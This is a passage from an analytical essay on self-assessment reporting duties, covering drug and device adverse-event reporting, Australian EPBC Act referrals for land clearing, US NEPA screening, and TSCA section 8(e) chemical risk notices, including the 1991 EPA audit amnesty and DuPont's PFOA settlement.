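Like the school board in Skellefteå, Roche had failed to look for the risk. Its staff collected the reports for billing and did not treat them as safety information, so nobody judged whether an event was serious or unexpected. The number of reports Roche sent to regulators did not reveal the backlog. An inspection found it, and it took years of further work to establish that the backlog contained nothing alarming. Patients were lucky, because Roche had not known what was in the reports.

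### Too many reports from cancer trials

The FDA's cancer office had the opposite problem. From 2006 to 2014 it received an average of 17,686 urgent safety reports a year from trials, about 70 every working day. Jarow and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, reviewed a random sample of 160 reports submitted in 2015. Only 22 (14 percent) were informative, according to the summary of their audit on cancer.fr (2016). The rest contained nothing useful or did not meet the FDA's criteria for an urgent report.

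The sample had only 160 reports, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 20 percent. Even at 20 percent, staff would have had to read four useless reports for each useful one. According to Oncology Practice Management, Meredith Chuk, a medical officer in the cancer office, told a 2017 conference that the volume made valid warnings much harder to detect. Jarow complained that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often, in the words of Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

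Cancer trials are an extreme case. Many of the patients are dying, and most of what happens to them would have happened without the drug. When a patient with lung cancer dies of pneumonia, the sponsor can rarely prove that the drug played no part. Reporting the death takes a little of the FDA's time, but a sponsor that doesn't report it may have broken the law if the drug did contribute, so reporting everything is safer. Economists have a general theory of why penalties for failing to report can lead to over-reporting.

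The FDA had tried to prevent this. A 2010 rule began requiring evidence of a causal link, and guidance in 2012 explained the new requirements. According to CTTI, a partnership that works to improve clinical trials, the guidance told sponsors not to send urgent reports of individual cases that the drug did not appear to have caused, and people expected fewer and clearer reports. But reports per drug under investigation rose slightly after the 2010 rule. Jarow and his colleagues did their audit five years after the rule.

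The agency then put more weight on comparing groups of patients. Suppose 200 people in a trial take a new cancer drug and 200 take the standard one. A single heart attack means little, because some patients would have one anyway. But if 12 people on the new drug have heart attacks and only three on the standard drug do, the sponsor has a difference worth reporting. The FDA published draft guidance on such comparisons in December 2015 and a broader draft in 2021.

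Comparing the groups requires someone to know which patients are getting which drug, but in many trials neither the doctors nor the sponsor's staff may know, because it could bias their judgments. The final guidance, which the Federal Register (2025) announced in December 2025, changed the recommended methods so that sponsors would need this information less often. It also added advice for small drug programs and rare diseases. The guidance isn't binding, and it came 15 years after the rule it explains.

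This trigger depends heavily on the company's judgment, yet it led to over-reporting, while the duty to consult in data protection produces very few consultations. A likely reason is that people outside the sponsor also know when a patient in a trial collapses. OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting* explains that the doctors running the trial must tell the sponsor about every serious event as soon as feasible, generally within a day, whether or not they blame the drug. Hospitals also keep their own records. A sponsor that decides a death was unrelated to its drug therefore has to assume that somebody may later review that decision.

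### Late reports from device makers

Makers of medical devices have a similar duty. They have 30 days to report most deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but only five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to public health. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71 percent of the reports within the 30-day limit, 4.5 percent within 31 to 180 days, and 9.1 percent after more than 180 days.

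The remaining 15.5 percent had no date or an impossible one, such as a notification date later than the report date. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, or 16 percent of those with usable dates. Press coverage often gave a figure of more than 1.2 million late reports, which includes those without usable dates.

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives counts that can be used to compare the kinds of event.

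| Event | Reports | Known to be late | Share known to be late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 13% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14% |

Device makers apparently reported deaths more promptly than other events, unlike the drug companies in the earlier study. The comparison is shaky because the totals include reports without usable dates and because manufacturers often classify deaths as injuries or malfunctions. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4 percent of those for high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent for low-risk devices.

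Three of the 3,028 manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, and one of them, Becton Dickinson (BD), accounted for a quarter. BD told MedTech Dive that its late reports did not come from customer complaints it had delayed reporting. It said that after an FDA inspection in March 2020, it reviewed more than two million service records dating from 2018 and reported what it found. If that is right, BD had originally missed these events altogether, and it would have had fewer late reports in this study if it had never reviewed the records.

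Other late reports are harder to excuse. Schneider (2025), in *Study: Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, describes a glucose monitor whose maker reported steadily and on time for most of the period. All its late reports, which made up 7 percent of the late reports in the whole study, arrived in the month the company recalled the device, too late to serve as an early warning. Everhart and colleagues could not tell why manufacturers reported late. They say some may have been checking facts and others may have knowingly withheld information.

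Manufacturers supply more than 95 percent of the reports in the FDA's device database, so the agency has few other accounts to compare them with. Health workers rarely report harm from devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, a 2026 analysis of surveys on device safety, estimated that 45 percent of health workers had come across a harmful event involving a device and 17 percent had ever reported one.

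### Receipts, second channels and inspections

Even with these failures, companies escalate far more reliably here than organizations do under Article 36. One reason is that each report shows when the company received the information. US drug companies must include this date and keep records of all the events they know about for ten years, so an inspector can check the date on a doctor's letter against the report. Regulators can also use the dates without an inspection. Since September 2025, the EMA has sent every company an automated monthly account of how punctual its reports were.

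Patients and doctors provide another check because they can report directly to the regulator, though only about 5 percent of the reports the FDA received in the decade Ma and colleagues studied came this way. Even that may be enough to discourage concealment on a large scale. Suppose each patient who tells a company about a reaction has a one-in-twenty chance of also telling the regulator, independently of the others. The chance that the regulator would hear from none of the affected patients would be 95 percent if the company hid one report, but only about 8 percent (0.95^50) if it hid 50. The regulator would still have to notice that it had heard from the patient and not from the company. Ma and colleagues wanted the FDA to promote direct reporting mainly because it would save time, but it would also make such gaps easier to spot.

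Inspections matter most where both of these checks fail. Nobody outside Roche could have known that its support program held thousands of unread reports, and the dates on the reports Roche did send would not have revealed the missing ones. The weakness of inspections is that a company that learns from the Roche case will expect one to lead to years of remedial work and some bad publicity, but perhaps no fine. The criminal fines in the United States show that a company can pay much more when prosecutors conclude that it hid what it knew.

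The 15-day rule also leaves a company little room to decide that a death is too unimportant to report. Andrews writes that the maker of Acthar, a drug for a rare seizure disorder in infants, forwarded reports to the FDA showing that 20 children had died. The company did not mention the deaths as a risk in its financial filings, where it had more freedom to judge what investors needed to know.

These protections are weaker when the evidence of harm comes from the company's own research. In 1993 the manufacturer of gadodiamide, a dye that doctors inject before some scans, wrote a report describing fibrosis, a kind of scarring, in mice given the dye. Patients could not have told a regulator about this finding. Lawyers found the report in 2010.

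## Environmental review: deciding whether a project must be referred

In environmental review, a developer has to predict how its project will affect the surrounding land and wildlife, whereas a drug company reports a death after it has happened. Australia's Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act) uses a significance trigger. Anyone planning an action that is likely to have a "significant impact" on certain protected things must refer the plan to the federal government and wait for a decision. Whoever plans the action is responsible for working out whether this duty applies, according to a 2020 audit by the Australian National Audit Office.

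The Act protects nine kinds of "matter", including World Heritage sites, the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park and migratory species. Farmers mostly have to think about threatened species and threatened ecological communities, which are groups of native plants and animals that live together, such as a particular type of woodland.

Satellites photograph the whole country, so researchers can compare the land people cleared with the plans they referred. Few other self-assessment triggers can be independently checked this well.

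### One farm's decision

Suppose a cattle-farming family in central Queensland wants to clear 80 hectares of regrown woodland for pasture. The land drains toward the Great Barrier Reef, but the nearest creek is 300 metres away. The National Environmental Protection Agency (National EPA), which took over as the federal regulator in July 2026, sets out the steps for farmers in *Agriculture and the EPBC Act* (2026).

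The family first checks whether the clearing is exempt. The Act exempts lawful uses of land that began before 16 July 2000 and have continued since without expanding or intensifying. The family has grazed cattle there since the 1980s and might once have relied on this exemption. Since December 2025, however, it has not covered clearing on land that has gone 15 years or more without being cleared, or within 50 metres of a watercourse, wetland or drainage line in the reef's catchment. The family last cleared the block in 2004, so the clearing is not exempt. Queensland's maps may allow it under state law, but that does not change the federal duty.

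Next the family outlines the block on a government website, which returns a list of protected species. The list shows koalas as "known to occur", a bird called the squatter pigeon as "likely to occur", and a turtle as "may occur". It deliberately includes species that may not be on the block. The family can cross off the turtle if the block has no water and its runoff can't reach any. If the family doesn't know whether the pigeons use the site, the guide says to assume they do.

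The family then has to decide whether the impact would be significant, which the guidelines define as "important, notable, or of consequence" in its context. Clearing might qualify if it broke up habitat so badly that a species was likely to decline, or if it disrupted breeding. "Likely" here means a "real or not remote chance", which can be less than even. There is no general threshold in hectares above which clearing counts as significant.

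The family can also change the plan to keep the 20 hectares with the oldest trees and a strip that connects them to the neighbor's woodland. It may then conclude that clearing the other 60 would do no significant harm. The family takes its own safeguards into account before deciding whether to refer the project, much as an organization does when it judges residual risk under the GDPR.

The guide treats clearing regrowth as a medium risk if the regrowth qualifies as a threatened community. Under its advice, the family should write down its reasoning and consider a free meeting with the regulator, though officials there won't say whether the family has to refer the clearing. The family doesn't submit its self-assessment to anyone but should keep it for at least five years, because the regulator may ask for it if officials suspect the family reached the wrong conclusion.

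If the family refers the plan, the regulator publishes it, invites comments and has 20 business days to decide whether it needs approval. If the plan does need approval, the assessment can take from three months to a couple of years, and the family can't start clearing until it is over. A family that decides not to refer its plan can start as soon as state law allows.

### What the satellite maps show

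Michelle Ward and colleagues tested the referral duty on a national scale in *Lots of loss with little scrutiny* (2019). They compared satellite data on forest and woodland with the ranges of 1,638 threatened species, migratory species and threatened communities. Between 2000 and 2017, people cleared more than 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat, and over 93 percent of that area had not been referred to the federal government. Koalas lost about a million hectares, or 2.3 percent of their potential habitat, and the Mount Cooper striped skink, a lizard, lost 25 percent.

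Martin Taylor of WWF-Australia, a conservation group, was one of the senior researchers. He told the University of Queensland (2019) that it was hard to see how so much unassessed clearing could be "other than unlawful". The study doesn't establish that, for three reasons. The maps mark where a species could live, and a cleared patch may not have had any koalas in it. Some of the clearing was exempt, for example as a continuing use of the land. And losing a few hectares of a widespread species' habitat isn't always legally significant. (The maps also leave out native grassland, so the study missed some clearing of threatened habitat too.)

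The 93 percent is therefore not a rate of violation. Judging the trigger requires knowing its sensitivity, meaning the share of clearing that should have been referred and was. About 0.54 million hectares were referred and 7.16 million were not. If all of the referred clearing needed a referral, and only one in five of the other hectares did, then landholders and companies referred about 27 percent of what they should have. Under the same assumption about the referred clearing, the figure would reach 90 percent only if fewer than one in a hundred of the unreferred hectares needed a referral. It is hard to believe that the exemptions and the significance test excuse more than 99 percent of the unreferred clearing.

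WWF-Australia (2020) tried to narrow the range with a stricter count for Queensland. It included only habitat where the government's maps showed a species as known or likely to occur, and only bushland at least 15 years old. It counted a species on a property only if the species had lost at least one hectare of known habitat there, or two hectares of known and likely habitat combined. It still found 246,582 hectares cleared between 2016 and 2018, on 4,794 properties, with no sign of a matching referral. More than 90% of the clearing was for livestock pasture.

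WWF-Australia, which campaigns against land clearing, chose the one- and two-hectare cutoffs itself. It defended them by citing a successful prosecution over half a hectare, but that case concerned a critically endangered ecosystem, and a court might well be more lenient about two hectares of likely pigeon habitat. The method also does not exclude clearing that was exempt as a continuing use. The cutoffs matter less than they might, though, because most of the clearing happened on a small number of properties, at a scale much harder to dismiss as trivial. Owners cleared more than 60 hectares of habitat on each of 740 properties, which together accounted for 81 percent of the total, an average of about 270 hectares per property.

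The Australian Conservation Foundation's estimate for koalas was similar to the national one. In Queensland and New South Wales, only 9 percent of the known and likely koala habitat destroyed between 2012 and 2017 went through the federal process. The foundation and WWF both took part in the national study, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the estimates were independent.

### Why landholders don't refer

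The researchers said in The Conversation that it was unclear why people referred so little. They suggested that some assess their own plans and conclude the impact won't be significant, some want to avoid the expense, and others don't know about the Act or disregard it.

Farmers account for most of the gap. The researchers found that agricultural developers made only 1.3 percent of referrals, although clearing for pasture was the main cause of habitat loss. A government-commissioned review of farming and the Act, which WWF-Australia quotes, put agriculture's share at 2.7 percent (165 of 6,002 referrals). Both shares are small, and they probably differ because the two sources classified projects differently. Among the Queensland referrals that WWF-Australia matched to clearing, nine were for sewage plants and eight were for agriculture.

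The referral fee can't be the main reason. In 2019, only businesses with a turnover of more than A$10 million a year had to pay the A$6,577 fee, which leaves out most family farms. Fear of refusal doesn't explain much either. The government had refused only 21 of the 6,253 referrals the audit office counted up to June 2019.

Delay and the cost of experts are more plausible deterrents. A referral can require wildlife surveys that are only possible at certain times of year, and the guide recommends hiring a consultant. In 2018–19 the government made only 20 of 368 key decisions within the legal time limit, and its final approvals were 116 days late on average. A farmer who wanted to sow grass before the rains therefore had a good reason to decide that the impact wasn't significant.

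Ignorance of the law probably matters as well. Samuel (2020) pointed out in *Independent Review of the EPBC Act*, the second of the ten-yearly reviews the Act requires, that most Australians never deal with the law and some deal with it only once. A farmer who clears land once a decade gets little practice in applying it, and the list of threatened species keeps changing. When Queensland and New South Wales changed their own clearing rules, many landholders were unsure whether the federal duty still applied, although it hadn't changed.

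Measuring how much each cause contributes would take a different kind of study, such as one that asks the owners of a random sample of the 740 Queensland properties for their self-assessments. This would separate errors of judgment, where an owner assessed carefully but reached the wrong conclusion, from cases where the owner had never heard of the Act. Nobody seems to have done this. The record-keeping advice in the new guide would make such a study easier where owners follow it.

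Some landholders do refer voluntarily. According to the National EPA, their reasons have included wanting legal certainty before selling a property and worrying that somebody might complain about the work. A paddock on a private road attracts fewer questions than a mine or a housing estate, which has buyers, lenders and neighbors who may ask about federal approval. This may be why urban developers and mining companies made most of the referrals.

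### The government's own screening

A referral helps only if the government can tell which projects are harmful. By June 2019 it had decided that 1,846 of the referred projects needed approval (the Act calls these "controlled actions"), that 4,038 did not, and that ten were clearly unacceptable. The rest had lapsed, had been withdrawn or were still awaiting a decision.

The government decided that about two-thirds of the referrals it ruled on did not need approval. In the terms the CDC uses for disease reporting, the trigger's predictive value was only about 31 percent. It looks as if developers who use the system over-report, while farmers who don't use it severely under-report. The low figure may also mean that the government let projects proceed that it should have examined.

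Natalya Maitz and colleagues at the University of Queensland tested this second possibility by comparing the habitat that developers cleared under two groups of referred projects in Queensland and New South Wales between 2000 and 2015: those the government had thought likely to have a significant impact and those it had not. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups, according to the University of Queensland (2023). About half of the threatened species' habitat lost, or 8,176 hectares, was cleared under projects that the government had let through as unlikely to do significant harm, according to the Biodiversity Council's *New study finds EPBC Act assessment decisions are having little effect* (2024). For the tiger quoll, a spotted marsupial carnivore, the share was 82 percent.

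Maitz concluded that the classification was "more or less worthless", which goes a little further than the evidence supports. Habitat area isn't a full measure of harm, since ten hectares where a rare bird nests can matter more than a hundred that it flies over. Officials may have been weighing habitat quality as well, though they left little evidence of it. Taylor, who also worked on this study, said that neither the Act nor the regulator had been able to give clear thresholds, such as a number of hectares for a given species. Landholders therefore have to guess what the government will call significant, when the government hasn't clearly defined it.

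Better screening alone would not have saved much habitat. Developers cleared the 8,176 hectares over 15 years in two states, after the government let their projects proceed. By WWF-Australia's count, landholders in Queensland cleared about 30 times as much in two years without referring the clearing.

### Weak enforcement and the reforms of 2025

The government knew about the missing referrals long before the satellite study. The audit office had noted in earlier audits that the environment department was unlikely to be receiving referrals for every project that needed one. In November 2017 the department's own compliance staff listed large amounts of unreferred farm clearing among the main risks. The department did not consider how to respond until September 2018, and then left many of the proposed actions to a coming review of the Act or to its normal business.

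Samuel's review found that enforcement relied heavily on tip-offs from the public. In two decades, only 41 breaches had led to any compliance outcome, and ten of those concerned the wildlife trade. Even if just one in 20 of the properties on WWF-Australia's list had broken the law, that would be about 240 cases in two years in a single state.

The penalties were mostly small. Between 2010 and 2020 the regulator issued 22 on-the-spot fines for breaking approval conditions, totalling less than A$230,000. The council of Orange, a town in New South Wales, collected five times as much in parking fines in one year. Some penalties were larger. For example, one company agreed to spend A$2.1 million regrowing 31.5 hectares of woodland.

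The regulator could issue those fines only to holders of an approval. If somebody cleared protected habitat without referring the project, the regulator had to go to court or use another slow procedure. This made companies that referred their projects easier to punish than companies that didn't, even though the law depends on people coming forward.

Parliament passed a large package of amendments in late 2025, which took effect in stages over the following year. *Federal environmental reform* (2026), a guide by the law firm Allens, lists the changes. The maximum civil penalty for the most serious breaches can now reach three times what the offender gained, or 10 percent of annual turnover for a company, up to a cap. A penalty tied to the gain should be harder to treat as a business expense. The head of the National EPA can also order somebody to stop work that is causing or risks causing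 serious damage. These orders last up to 14 days and can be renewed once, according to the National EPA's *Next tranche of environment protection reforms and National Environmental Standards* (2026).

For farmers, the limit on the exemption for continuing use may matter more than the penalties. A landholder and a regulator could argue for a long time about whether grazing has "continued" since 2000 without intensifying. The reform partly replaced that judgment with a question both can answer from satellite images, whether anyone has cleared the block in the past 15 years, and the guide tells farmers how to check. If the exemption doesn't apply, though, the family in Queensland still decides for itself whether the impact is significant.

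The new audit powers have a similar gap. The agency can demand an audit connected with an approval, order or exemption that it oversees, but this doesn't clearly cover a farm that assessed its own project and never referred it. For those farms, the agency will have to rely on satellite images, complaints and requests for self-assessments. It should have more money for this than its predecessor did. The governing Australian Labor Party's *New era for Australia's environment* gives the funding as more than A$250 million over two years, though the agency also enforces laws on hazardous waste, sea dumping and several other subjects.

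The minister and the head of the agency can now publish rulings on how parts of the Act apply to particular cases. A ruling could specify how many hectares of koala habitat count as significant, which would help both farmers and prosecutors. The last amendments, including stricter tests for approving projects, took effect on December 1, 2026. That day Matt Canavan, leader of the Nationals, a party with a mainly rural base, warned that farmers faced confusing and unfair guidelines (Beef Central, *Warning as EPBC laws come into effect today*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether farmers will refer projects more often.

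### How US agencies screen their own projects

In the United States, a government agency does the first screening. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, applies to federal agencies' own actions, such as building a dam, and to private projects that need their permission or money. The agency assigns each action to one of three levels of review. The shares below are estimates by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published them in 2014.

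| Level of review | What the agency does | Share of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Categorical exclusion | places the action in a class that normally has no significant effect | about 95% |
| Environmental assessment | writes a shorter study to find out whether the effects would be significant | under 5% |
| Environmental impact statement | studies the effects and the alternatives in full and takes public comments | under 1% |

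These figures are rough because the auditor found that agencies didn't routinely count the first two kinds. Most federal actions are as minor as repairing a trail, so the low share of full statements doesn't show that agencies are avoiding them.

Agencies have a strong reason to avoid a full statement, since the council calculated that those finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. They often avoid one by promising mitigation. Suppose an agency wants to build a road across a wetland, and its assessment concludes that the road would do significant damage. The agency can promise to add culverts to keep the water moving, not to build during the nesting season, and to restore another wetland nearby. If it then judges that the remaining damage would not be significant, it issues a "mitigated finding of no significant impact" and skips the full statement.

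This may be better for the wetland, because the agency has made the road less harmful, and a full statement would only have required it to describe the harm. But the finding depends on promises about the future. If the culverts clog or nobody restores the second wetland, the road will do the damage that would have required a full statement, and by then it will be open to traffic.

The Queensland family can rely on promises in the same way, but its self-assessment is not made public. A US agency's assessment and finding are public, so a local group can read the promises and sue if they look inadequate. This outside check has substituted for a stricter trigger, since an agency that expects a lawsuit has reason to write a careful assessment.

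Recent changes have weakened that check. In 2024 the council began requiring agencies to prepare a monitoring plan for any mitigation that such a finding relied on. In April 2025, following an order by President Trump, the council withdrew all its NEPA regulations, including this one, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Each agency now follows its own procedures. In May 2025, in a case about a proposed railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what a review should cover and in how much detail.

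Since 2023, private developers have also been able to write the assessment or impact statement for their own project, under the agency's supervision. A July 2025 law lets them pay 125 percent of a review's expected cost to get a deadline of six months for an assessment or one year for a full statement. The agency still signs the finding, but it may have less time to check a document that the developer wrote.

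## Chemicals: reporting evidence of substantial risk

Outsiders can't see the toxicity studies in a chemical company's files the way they can see cleared land in satellite images. Under section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, the company itself decides which of those studies the government needs to see. Since January 1, 1977, anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical has had to inform the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They are exempt if they know that the agency already has the information.

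This is a significance trigger, like Australia's duty to refer a project, but it burdens the company less. Reporting doesn't start an approval process, so the company can keep selling the chemical while the EPA reads the notice. The EPA estimates that a notice takes about 50 hours of staff time, mostly to evaluate the data.

The duty covers only information that a company already has. Companies need not search for more, according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, a 2009 filing with the White House budget office. A company that never tests its solvent on animals therefore has no test results to report. Nearly all notices come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because smaller ones can't afford the tests. Only about 35 companies a year sent any notices from 2022 to 2024, according to the 2026 version of the filing.

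### Who decides what is substantial

The EPA's *Statement of Interpretation and Enforcement Policy; Notification of Substantial Risk* (1978) first explained how the agency read the law. A company must weigh how serious an effect is against how likely it is to occur. The more serious the effect, the less it may rely on low exposure as a reason not to report. For cancer and birth defects, the EPA assumes exposure.

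Suppose a company feeds a new additive to rats. Liver tumors develop in 12 of the 50 rats on the highest dose and in 2 of the 50 rats given no additive. The company's toxicologist might reason that this strain of rat is prone to such tumors, that two older studies found nothing, and that workers handle the additive only in sealed equipment. Weighing all this together, the toxicologist concludes that the risk is small and files the study away.

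That could be good science, but the EPA wants the report anyway. In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), the agency complained that some companies were "wrongly discounting" serious findings through this kind of weighing. It told them to consider a significant increase in tumors for immediate reporting, without further evaluation. It also told them not to discount birth defects just because the mothers were poisoned too, or dismiss a serious effect just because the chemical was still in the laboratory and they believed nobody was exposed to it. The EPA argued that information that reasonably supports a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion itself.

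This left companies with much less discretion. Whether a study found significantly more tumors is a narrower question than whether a chemical is dangerous, and an outsider who obtained the study could check the answer.

The EPA took longer to finalize its guidance on contamination. It suspended that part of its 1978 policy while it was running the audit program, proposed new wording in 1993 and again in 1995, and published the final version in June 2003. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) requires a report only if the chemical is known to cause serious harm, it has spread widely and unexpectedly, and people or wildlife have had significant exposure or are likely to. Finding a chemical in a river is therefore not enough on its own. The guidance also lengthened the deadline for written notices from 15 working days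 to 30 calendar days.

EPA acknowledges in its answers to companies' questions that the guidance, unlike the law, isn't binding, so a company can still argue that it read the law differently. But the employees who manage its reporting have a reason to be careful, because EPA's *Reporting Requirements* warns that they can be personally liable, even criminally, if the company fails to report.

Nobody outside the companies sees the cases they decide not to report. When the EPA estimated the paperwork burden in 2009, it assumed that companies considered but did not report one case for every two they reported.

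### The 1991 Compliance Audit Program

By early 1991, several enforcement cases had led the EPA to suspect that companies were withholding studies. Companies complained that the penalties were high enough to discourage anyone from searching old files. They had a point, because a company that found 200 unreported studies would have gathered evidence of 200 violations. Some also accused the EPA of changing its interpretation of the law, which the agency denied.

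The EPA then offered a one-time deal. A company that signed up would search its files, send in every study it should have reported, and have a senior official certify that the search was complete. It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to $1 million in total. In return, the EPA gave up any further civil penalties for reporting those studies late. If a company decided a study was not reportable and the EPA later disagreed, the ordinary penalties applied.

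Originally, a company also had to agree that each study it submitted was a violation. In April 1991, EPA (1991) changed the terms so that companies neither admitted nor denied a violation. It also moved the deadline from October 1991 to the end of February 1992 and allowed extensions for companies with many records.

In all, 123 companies joined and sent in about 10,500 notices. The EPA ended the program in May 1996 and announced the settlements that October. The table compares these notices with ordinary reporting, using totals from the EPA's 2009 and 2026 filings.

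| Notices | Number | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reporting, 1977 to June 2005 | about 5,600 | about 195 |
| Audit program, 123 companies | about 10,500 | one-time |
| All reporting, July 2005 to mid-December 2025 | about 9,200 | about 450 |

The 123 companies submitted more notices under the program than the whole industry did in the 20 years after mid-2005. At the ordinary rate before then, 10,500 notices would have taken more than 50 years to arrive.

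This is rare direct evidence of under-reporting. With most self-assessment triggers, researchers have to infer the missing reports from sources such as satellite maps or hospital records. Here, companies searched their own files and produced the studies they had not reported. They had held these studies while the EPA was receiving a couple of hundred notices a year.

### How many of the studies were really overdue

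The program's terms also encouraged companies to send studies that they didn't have to send. A company with a doubtful animal study, such as one showing a slight rise in benign tumors at a very high dose, would pay at most $6,000 if it sent the study, but risked the full penalty later if it didn't. A company that had submitted 167 animal studies had reached the $1 million cap, so sending more cost nothing. The average participant sent 85 notices, but a large company could easily have sent several hundred.

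The 10,500 notices are therefore an upper limit on what the participants had failed to report, assuming they searched thoroughly. If ordinary notices arrived at a steady rate, companies sent about 2,700 in the 14 years before the program. Sensitivity, the share of reportable cases that companies reported, then depends on how many of the program's notices were really overdue.

| Share of the program's notices that were overdue | Overdue notices | Sensitivity before 1991 |
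| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10,500 | 20% |
| One in five | 2,100 | 56% |
| One in ten | 1,050 | 72% |

Even if companies sent nine in ten of the studies only as a precaution, they had failed to report more than a quarter of what they should have. The true share was probably higher, because the calculation leaves out everything in the files of companies that didn't join and treats every ordinary notice as one that the law required.

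We can infer little about motive from the count. Some companies may have hidden bad news, while others may have weighed the evidence honestly, as the toxicologist did with the rats, but used a stricter test than the EPA wanted. The volunteers also weren't a random sample, since companies that had reported everything, or were confident nobody would ever look, had no reason to join. A panel of outside toxicologists could have settled much of this by judging a few hundred randomly chosen notices.

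It is also unclear how much the amnesty improved later reporting. First-time notices rose to an average of 390 a year in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. The EPA attributed the increase to better public access to information about chemical hazards and to publicity about its enforcement actions, the best known of which came in 2004.

### DuPont and PFOA

PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) is a synthetic chemical that DuPont used at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia to make Teflon and other plastics. In 2004 the EPA accused the company of failing to report what it knew about the chemical. The agency added four more alleged violations in 2005, for a total of eight.

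Seven of the eight were under section 8(e), and the other was under a federal waste law. According to the EPA's settlement announcement, DuPont obtained the unreported information between 1981 and 2004. It concerned human health, environmental contamination and toxicity in animals. Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration* describes the complaint as focusing on contamination at the plant that DuPont allegedly knew about from 1981, and on the results of studies into possible birth defects.

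*DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005) quotes a DuPont spokesperson's argument that the company and the EPA interpreted the reporting duty differently. This defense looks stronger for contamination than for birth defects. The EPA had no settled guidance on contamination for about ten years, and under the new guidance, the mere presence of a chemical in the environment was not reportable. But since at least 1991, birth defects had been on the EPA's short list of effects to report without further weighing. DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability, so no court decided who was right.

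DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, which EPA described as the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any federal environmental law. The company also committed $6.25 million to two projects. BuildingGreen's *DuPont Fined by EPA* reports that $5 million was for research into whether nine of DuPont's other products could break down into PFOA, and the rest for chemistry teaching in schools near the plant.

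The penalty comes to about $1.3 million per alleged violation. Under the audit program, a company could have handed over a ten-year-old study of effects in humans for $15,000. On those figures, waiting was a bad bet for a company that expected to be found out. For one that thought it had a 1 percent chance of being found out, the expected penalty was about $13,000, slightly less than the price of coming forward. (This leaves out lawsuits and damage to its reputation, which a company would also fear if it did report.)

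### What the EPA did with the notices

The EPA wrote in its 2009 filing that it reviewed all notices shortly after they arrived. This first review is a quick screening to decide which chemicals need a closer look and which other offices to notify. It doesn't cover other toxicity studies of the same chemical or how many people are exposed to it. The EPA has used the notices in hazard assessments, public advisories and rules that require more testing. Some companies also told the agency that they had warned workers, changed labels or stopped production because of the findings they reported.

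Screening is only an early step toward regulation. The GAO (2005), Congress's auditor, found that the EPA did not routinely assess the risks of all the chemicals already on the market, partly because the law left the agency to obtain the data at its own expense.

For years the public could at least read the notices, apart from the parts that companies claimed were confidential. The EPA posted 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). It then posted only two from 2019 until late 2021. The agency told Bloomberg Law that the employee who updated the website had retired and that the law didn't require it to keep the site current. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021) reported that anyone who wanted to see a new notice immediately had to visit the agency's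 headquarters in Washington.

In January 2022 PEER, an advocacy group for government environmental staff, sued for the missing notices, which by then numbered more than 1,300. The EPA began posting them again on January 25. EPA (2022) blamed the lapse on limited resources and said the agency's own staff could see the notices throughout. PEER disputed this, saying the agency had also stopped adding them to its internal databases. The Intercept also reported that staff had trouble getting access.

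A later announcement suggests that access wasn't the only problem. EPA (2025) announced in October that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices awaiting review and routing to the right offices. It had flagged 920 of them as high interest. EPA credited the Trump administration and said the backlog had grown over the previous four years. But companies send about 550 notices a year, or about 2,200 in four years, so part of the backlog was probably older.

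The EPA therefore judged nearly a third of the notices in the backlog worth passing on, and many had presumably waited for years. These 920 notices don't necessarily all concern dangerous chemicals, because the EPA also routes notices by category, such as pesticides or chemicals made in large volumes. Still, a company that reported in those years could have met its 30-day deadline without anyone at the EPA evaluating its study.

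According to the 2026 filing, the EPA's share of the work is 3,963 hours a year, or about two full-time employees, which is small for a federal agency. About 65 EPA staff now get automatic weekly emails when a new notice may concern them. The emails should get notices to the right people faster, but they don't oblige anyone to act. The filing repeats the assurance that the EPA reviews all notices shortly after receipt, and doesn't mention the backlog.

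The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, has urged the EPA to make more use of the notices when deciding how to manage the risks of new chemicals. The agency replied that it had done such analysis before and planned to continue. It also conceded that its guidance for companies was out of date and promised a new draft for comment in 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit* (2026), lawyers saw a chance to have ambiguities cleared up. The EPA plans to clarify, among other points, how much contamination a company must find before it has to report.

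## Virus research: a growth limit that required a halt and a report

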